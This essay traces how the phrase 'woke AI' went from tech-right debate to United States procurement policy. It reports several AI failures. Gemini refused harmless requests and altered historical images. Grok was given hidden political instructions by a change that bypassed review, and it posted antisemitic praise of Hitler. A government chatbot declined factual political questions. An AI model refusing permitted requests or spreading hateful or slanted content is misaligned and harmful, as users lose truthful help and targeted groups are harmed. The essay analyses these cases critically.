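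Rufo and Andreessen had known each other's arguments for some time. Smith (2025) reports in *The group chats that changed America*, published by the news site Semafor, that both belonged to a private group on the messaging app Signal that began in 2020. It broke up in July 2021, after two members co-wrote an article opposing laws against teaching critical race theory and Andreessen reacted furiously. Rufo told Smith that he had considered such chats a good investment of his time, a way "to radicalize tech elites". Sriram Krishnan, who set up dozens of other groups for Andreessen's circle, later became a White House adviser on AI. The chats are evidence of an alliance between activists and investors. But Smith doesn't mention "woke AI" and the group's messages have disappeared, so there is no evidence here that anyone in the chats planned how to use the phrase.

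### Gemini's founding fathers

The best-known example came from Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. About three weeks after it became able to make pictures of people, users began posting its images of Black founding fathers, a female Pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Gemini also often failed to produce pictures of white people when asked, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Google stopped it from making images of people. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable".

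Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Image models learn from collections in which most people are white and most doctors are men, so a model without further tuning may answer every request for a doctor with a white man. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when a request left their appearance open, as with "someone walking a dog". The tuning failed to allow for requests that already determined how people should look, so Gemini also showed a range of people when asked for the founding fathers. Separately, Raghavan wrote, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Google had not wanted it to refuse to depict any group.

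The first half of Google's explanation is convincing. A rule without exceptions would produce these pictures, including the non-white Nazi, which no progressive would have wanted. The second half is incomplete because general caution does not explain why the model handled requests for white people so badly. It may have learned to associate such requests with racist material, much as ChatGPT may have learned to treat Trump's name as a warning sign, but Google did not say so.

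Andreessen gave a simpler explanation in December 2024, when he told Bari Weiss of The Free Press that what users experience is "100% intentional" and "how you get black George Washington at Google". He said AI companies had watched social media firms build a "censorship machine" over a decade, decided to build theirs at the start, and "were born woke". UnHerd (2024) reported that he expected AI to become the "control layer" for health, education and government, and thought the worst possible world would be one run by an AI "programmed to lie". He had added the word "woke" and Musk's point about lying to the argument about censorship he had made two years earlier.

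Andreessen was right that people at Google had deliberately tuned the system for diversity, as Raghavan says. But they could want variety among dog walkers without wanting to falsify history. In a fuller quotation in WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, Andreessen also described an override requiring that "Everybody has to be Black". Gemini drew Asian founding fathers too, which such an instruction would not produce. WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reports that AI scholars see no proof that any company has intentionally designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers and censor conservative views. Gemini's image tuning is probably the closest to an exception, because progressives tend to value ethnic variety more, but Google also had a commercial reason to want it in a product with users all over the world.

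### Five behaviours and three senses

Critics have used "woke AI" to describe left-leaning answers, deliberate ideological design, and any restriction on what a model will say or do. The table sorts five behaviours by these senses. The last behaviour, accepting human correction, means that a model lets people stop it, retrain it or change its instructions.

| Behaviour | Left-leaning answer | Deliberate ideological design | Restriction |
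|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a poem about Trump but writing one about Biden | Yes, in effect | No good evidence | Yes |
| Adding diversity to image requests | Arguably | Partly: Google intended the variety but not the errors | No |
| Refusing instructions for weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Refusing to encourage self-harm | No | No | Yes |
| Accepting human correction | No | No | Yes |

The diversity row fits the broad sense poorly, because in the most famous example of woke AI, Gemini added something users had not requested rather than restricting what they could get. The next two rows have almost no political content. A paired prompt can't reveal a double standard in refusals to explain how to make nerve gas, because the request has no Republican or Democratic version. Some cases are borderline, and a chatbot that would not explain how to clean a legally owned rifle could fairly be accused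 of taking a side on guns. Critics of woke AI need models to be correctable as much as anyone does, since nobody can fix a slanted model that resists being changed.

The broad sense was never universal, even on the tech right. In a 2023 blog post Andreessen argued for developing AI quickly, and Fortune (2025) describes how that outlook came to sideline AI ethics and safety. Musk, however, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he launched xAI with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as its adviser. Neither action fits the view that AI safety is just another name for censorship. According to Fortune (2024), Sacks once posted that he found "something unsettling" in OpenAI's mission to create artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as humans) and later deleted the post.

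By 2025 "woke AI" also had a narrower definition, a system that someone has deliberately manipulated so that its outputs favour or exclude a political or cultural viewpoint, whether of the left or the right. This definition leaves out accidental bias and refusals to help with weapons. It includes the silence of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and would also cover some of what happened to Musk's own chatbot.

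### Grok as a test case

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots that Musk considered left-leaning. Subscribers to X, his renamed Twitter, got access in early December, and within days some conservatives were disappointed. Grok had answered yes when a user asked whether trans women are real women, and another user suggested that "woke programmers" had captured it, as Know Your Meme's *Conservatives Are Worrying That Elon Musk's 'Grok AI' Has 'Gone Woke'* (2023) recorded. The psychologist Jordan Peterson found it "almost as woke" as ChatGPT and blamed the academic writing in its training data. Musk blamed the internet, which he said was "overrun with woke nonsense", and promised that Grok would improve, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*.

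That is close to Rozado's explanation for ChatGPT's lean. Musk had not applied that explanation to OpenAI, which he accused of training its model to lie.

Grok's later failures were of a different kind. In February 2025 users found that it had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that Babuschkin, by then an engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or taxes. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. The company's statement, quoted by Gizmodo, said the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue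 Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that whoever made the change had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on.

By xAI's own account, employees had twice slipped political instructions into Grok. This is better evidence of deliberate manipulation than anyone has produced about ChatGPT, and neither instruction was progressive. The May instruction didn't work very well as propaganda, since at least one user got a reply from Grok that South African courts had called the genocide narrative "imagined".

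Over the 4 July weekend xAI openly changed Grok's instructions, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised and blamed an update containing "deprecated code", which had made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

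To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions that the company identified. Grok was told that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and was told to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Together, these instructions help explain what happened, because a chatbot that matches the tone of a hateful post and is told not to worry about offence will probably write another hateful post.

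The economist Krugman overstated the case when he argued, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, that the only way to move Grok to the right was to get it to accept conspiracy theories. Rozado's RightWingGPT gave right-leaning answers to ordinary political questions, and xAI's explanation emphasized mimicry as much as politics. Musk returned to his 2023 explanation, posting on 13 July that the internet holds far more bad left-wing writing than bad right-wing writing because the right "doesn't write very much", as quoted by Maginative.

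A political lean and a lack of safeguards are separate problems, and loosening safety tuning did not make Grok more conservative or more truthful. Grok gave liberal answers in 2023 even though its owner opposed filters, and in July 2025, with its safeguards loosened, it praised Hitler. On the evening of 8 July, its account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which would count as censorship under Andreessen's equation.

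## How the phrase became United States government policy

Republicans adopted the complaint about leftwing ideas in AI before they adopted the phrase "woke AI". In its platform of July 2024, the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal President Biden's main executive order on AI, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Among other things, the order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and had told agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The platform has only two sentences on AI, and they don't specify which ideas were leftwing or distinguish the order's safety measures from those on discrimination.

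Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order did not use the word "woke", define bias or require anything of companies that sell AI to the government.

Vice President JD Vance repeated the message at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). The Christian Post reported that he also said American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". His remarks were close to Andreessen's 2022 equation, except that Vance listed avoiding excessive regulation and removing ideological bias as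 separate priorities.

### Sacks asks Rufo for a definition

The phrase entered United States government policy on 23 July 2025, when Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He announced it, with two other AI orders, at an event co-hosted by the All-In Podcast, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. Sacks co-hosts the podcast.

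Sacks wrote on X that when people asked him how to define "woke", he told them there was only one person to call, Rufo. Rufo wrote that week in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, that Sacks had asked him several weeks earlier how to define "woke AI" and what principles would keep the government from buying it. By both accounts, Rufo, who had helped spread the phrase in 2023, helped the White House define it two years later.

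Rufo began his answer by claiming that AI companies deliberately choose the values in their products. He cited Anthropic's published "constitution", a list of principles for its models that drew on the United Nations' human rights declaration and, he said, on critical race theory. He concluded that Anthropic had "what many consider the most left-wing-biased AI". But a list of principles is weak evidence of how a model answers, and Promptfoo's results that year suggested he was wrong.

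Rufo's argument also poses a problem for the order. If the choice of values is inevitable, as he wrote, then no model can be strictly neutral, and the government is choosing which values it prefers. He seems to partly accept this, because he ends by praising models "aligned with America's national interests".

### A combative preamble and a narrower rule

"Woke" appears only in the order's title. The preamble instead calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". Its definition of DEI in AI covers distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how outputs represent them, and discriminating. Almost anyone would consider the first a fault. But the definition also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and a model that accurately explained either concept to a student could be said to incorporate it.

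The order then gives three examples without naming any company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the founding fathers and Vikings, plainly a reference to the Gemini images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, much like ChatGPT's answer about the slur and the atomic bomb. Two of the three examples are about images, although the order covers only large language models, which it defines as models that answer in natural language. None is about parties, elections or economics, the subjects on which Rozado and others had done most of their measuring.

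The operative part tells agency heads to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

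The word "intentionally" excludes any lean that a model picks up by accident from its training text or its raters, so most of the evidence that made the phrase popular would not prove a breach of that sentence. The hidden instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump comes closer to a breach.

The rule is narrower still because vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by showing the government a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A company that openly told its model to favour one side might satisfy this part of the principle, but it would still have to explain how the model was a nonpartisan tool.

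The order binds federal agencies, including the military departments and wholly owned government corporations. It does not apply to Congress, the courts or the states, or to what companies offer the public. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. The order reaches companies only through their contracts with agencies. Those contracts must make the vendor pay the cost of removing its model if the agency cancels for noncompliance after giving the vendor reasonable time to fix the problem. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

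Legal caution may explain the gap between the two parts. A ban on selling models that discuss systemic racism would be easier for a company to challenge on free speech grounds than a requirement to be accurate and disclose its instructions.

### What a vendor has to do

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, 120 days to write instructions for agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 11 December, about three weeks late, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). They repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI".

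A housing agency that wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions, for example, must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Because the public will use the chatbot, the agency may also ask for details such as the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. It may also ask for the results of bias tests. Vought's example of such a test is "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", so federal purchasing guidance now includes the method that Hochman popularised with his screenshots.

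The guidance does not set a passing score or list forbidden opinions. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model and only requires information. Vought recognised that neutrality matters less for some products, such as a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. National security systems are exempt, though he encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should also revise existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

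The policy was still in force in late 2026, and agencies were applying it in different ways. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter on the principles. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, spent much of the year rewriting a standard clause. The clause named DEI in the March draft but not in the June draft, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

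Companies objected to the June draft too. Many contractors resell or build on models that other firms made. One trade group wrote that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

The version that became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October is much weaker. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the unbiased AI principles. A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. It must also report, within seven days, any significant change that materially increases bias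 in the model's outputs. The government can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend its use at any time.

The Pentagon kept more of the original language. On 20 October it gave its buyers templates for writing the unbiased AI principles into contracts and told them that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

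There is little evidence that the order has been enforced. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But Hickok (2026) wrote in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the administration had imposed none by March. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in warning the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing its "white genocide" posts and statements that appeared to question the Holocaust death toll. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, before the guidance existed, at 42 cents per agency. Anthropic lost government business in 2026 because of its limits on military use, not because its model had failed a neutrality test.

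### Choosing what to buy, or pressing companies to change

Supporters of the order argue that the government, as a customer, may decide what it buys. This is a strong argument when limited to the government's own purchases. An agency can reasonably refuse a chatbot that lectures benefit claimants about politics, just as it can require its staff to be nonpartisan at work. The order leaves companies free to sell any model they like to everyone else.

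Rufo went further, writing that the government is often the largest customer of big technology firms, so its contract terms would "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". Building a separate model for one customer is expensive, and a company might find it easier to retune the model that everyone uses. Rufo was relying on this effect on the wider market, which the order's critics fear.

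Critics also object that there is no agreed test of neutrality, as Anthropic conceded when it published its own measurements. The lack of a test gives officials a lot of discretion. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will for *'Hallelujah'* (2026) that she supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company behind it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final GSA clause left less room for "political weaponization" than the drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

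Hickok worried about nearly the opposite, that the rules were too loose. Vendors run their own bias tests, and complaints about a model's answers usually go to the vendor rather than the government. Both criticisms can be true, because vague rules that officials seldom enforce can have little effect on a favoured company and still frighten one that is out of favour. Hickok goes too far in arguing that language models have no mechanism for determining facts. They make mistakes, but an agency can measure how often they answer factual questions correctly, which makes truth-seeking much easier to test than neutrality.

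Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, put more direct pressure on AI companies. In July 2025, about two weeks before Trump's order, he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to demand information about how they trained their chatbots. He complained that chatbots had placed Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, and he treated the rankings as possible deception of consumers.

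The complaint has some merit, because such a ranking is largely a value judgement and a neutral chatbot might well decline to give one. But the argument about the government as customer does not justify Bailey's investigation. He was acting as a law enforcement official, not a buyer, and was investigating companies over an unflattering opinion of a politician from his own party.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

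On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. The strategy did not use the word "woke", but one paragraph barred the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and required it to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also ordered officials to develop benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days and to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days.

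In a speech three days later, Hegseth said the department would judge models on whether they were accurate and relevant, "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", and added, "Department of War AI will not be woke", Gizmodo reported. The memo had treated slanted answers and limits on use as separate problems, but in the speech he described the limits themselves as ideological.

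Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in such uses and would act legally, but insisted on unrestricted access (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 27 February Trump wrote on Truth Social that the country would never let "a radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Fortune, 2026) and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. The government also designated the company a supply chain risk, and GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes.

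Officials used the word "woke", and the president applied it to Anthropic by name. In the text that Newsquawk reproduced, he accused the company of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", a complaint that had little to do with what its model, Claude, says. The Pentagon's underlying argument is serious, because elected governments have a better claim than their suppliers to decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Anthropic could answer that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for uses it considers dangerous, and that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. Neither argument depends on anyone's views about race, gender or DEI, and many conservatives distrust government surveillance.

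This stretches the broad sense of "woke AI" further, because the restriction was in a company's contract terms as well as in its model. GSA's March draft again paired the two ideas by requiring AI providers to allow "any lawful Government purpose" and including the neutrality principles (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026).

### The government's own chatbot

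The administration launched its own chatbot on the website America.gov on 29 September 2026. It gave answers that contradicted Trump, and people mocked it as "woke". Soon afterwards it began declining to answer some political questions.

People were again using the label for particular answers, as they had at first, but the product now belonged to the administration that had promised to prevent woke AI. It is very unlikely that anyone deliberately designed this product to be progressive. When a chatbot contradicts a president, the chatbot may be slanted or the president may be wrong. If he is wrong, the truth-seeking principle requires the chatbot to contradict him. Declining the question avoids the embarrassment and looks neutral, but on a factual matter it denies the user the truthful answer that the order requires. Conservatives had complained about the same sort of refusal in ChatGPT.
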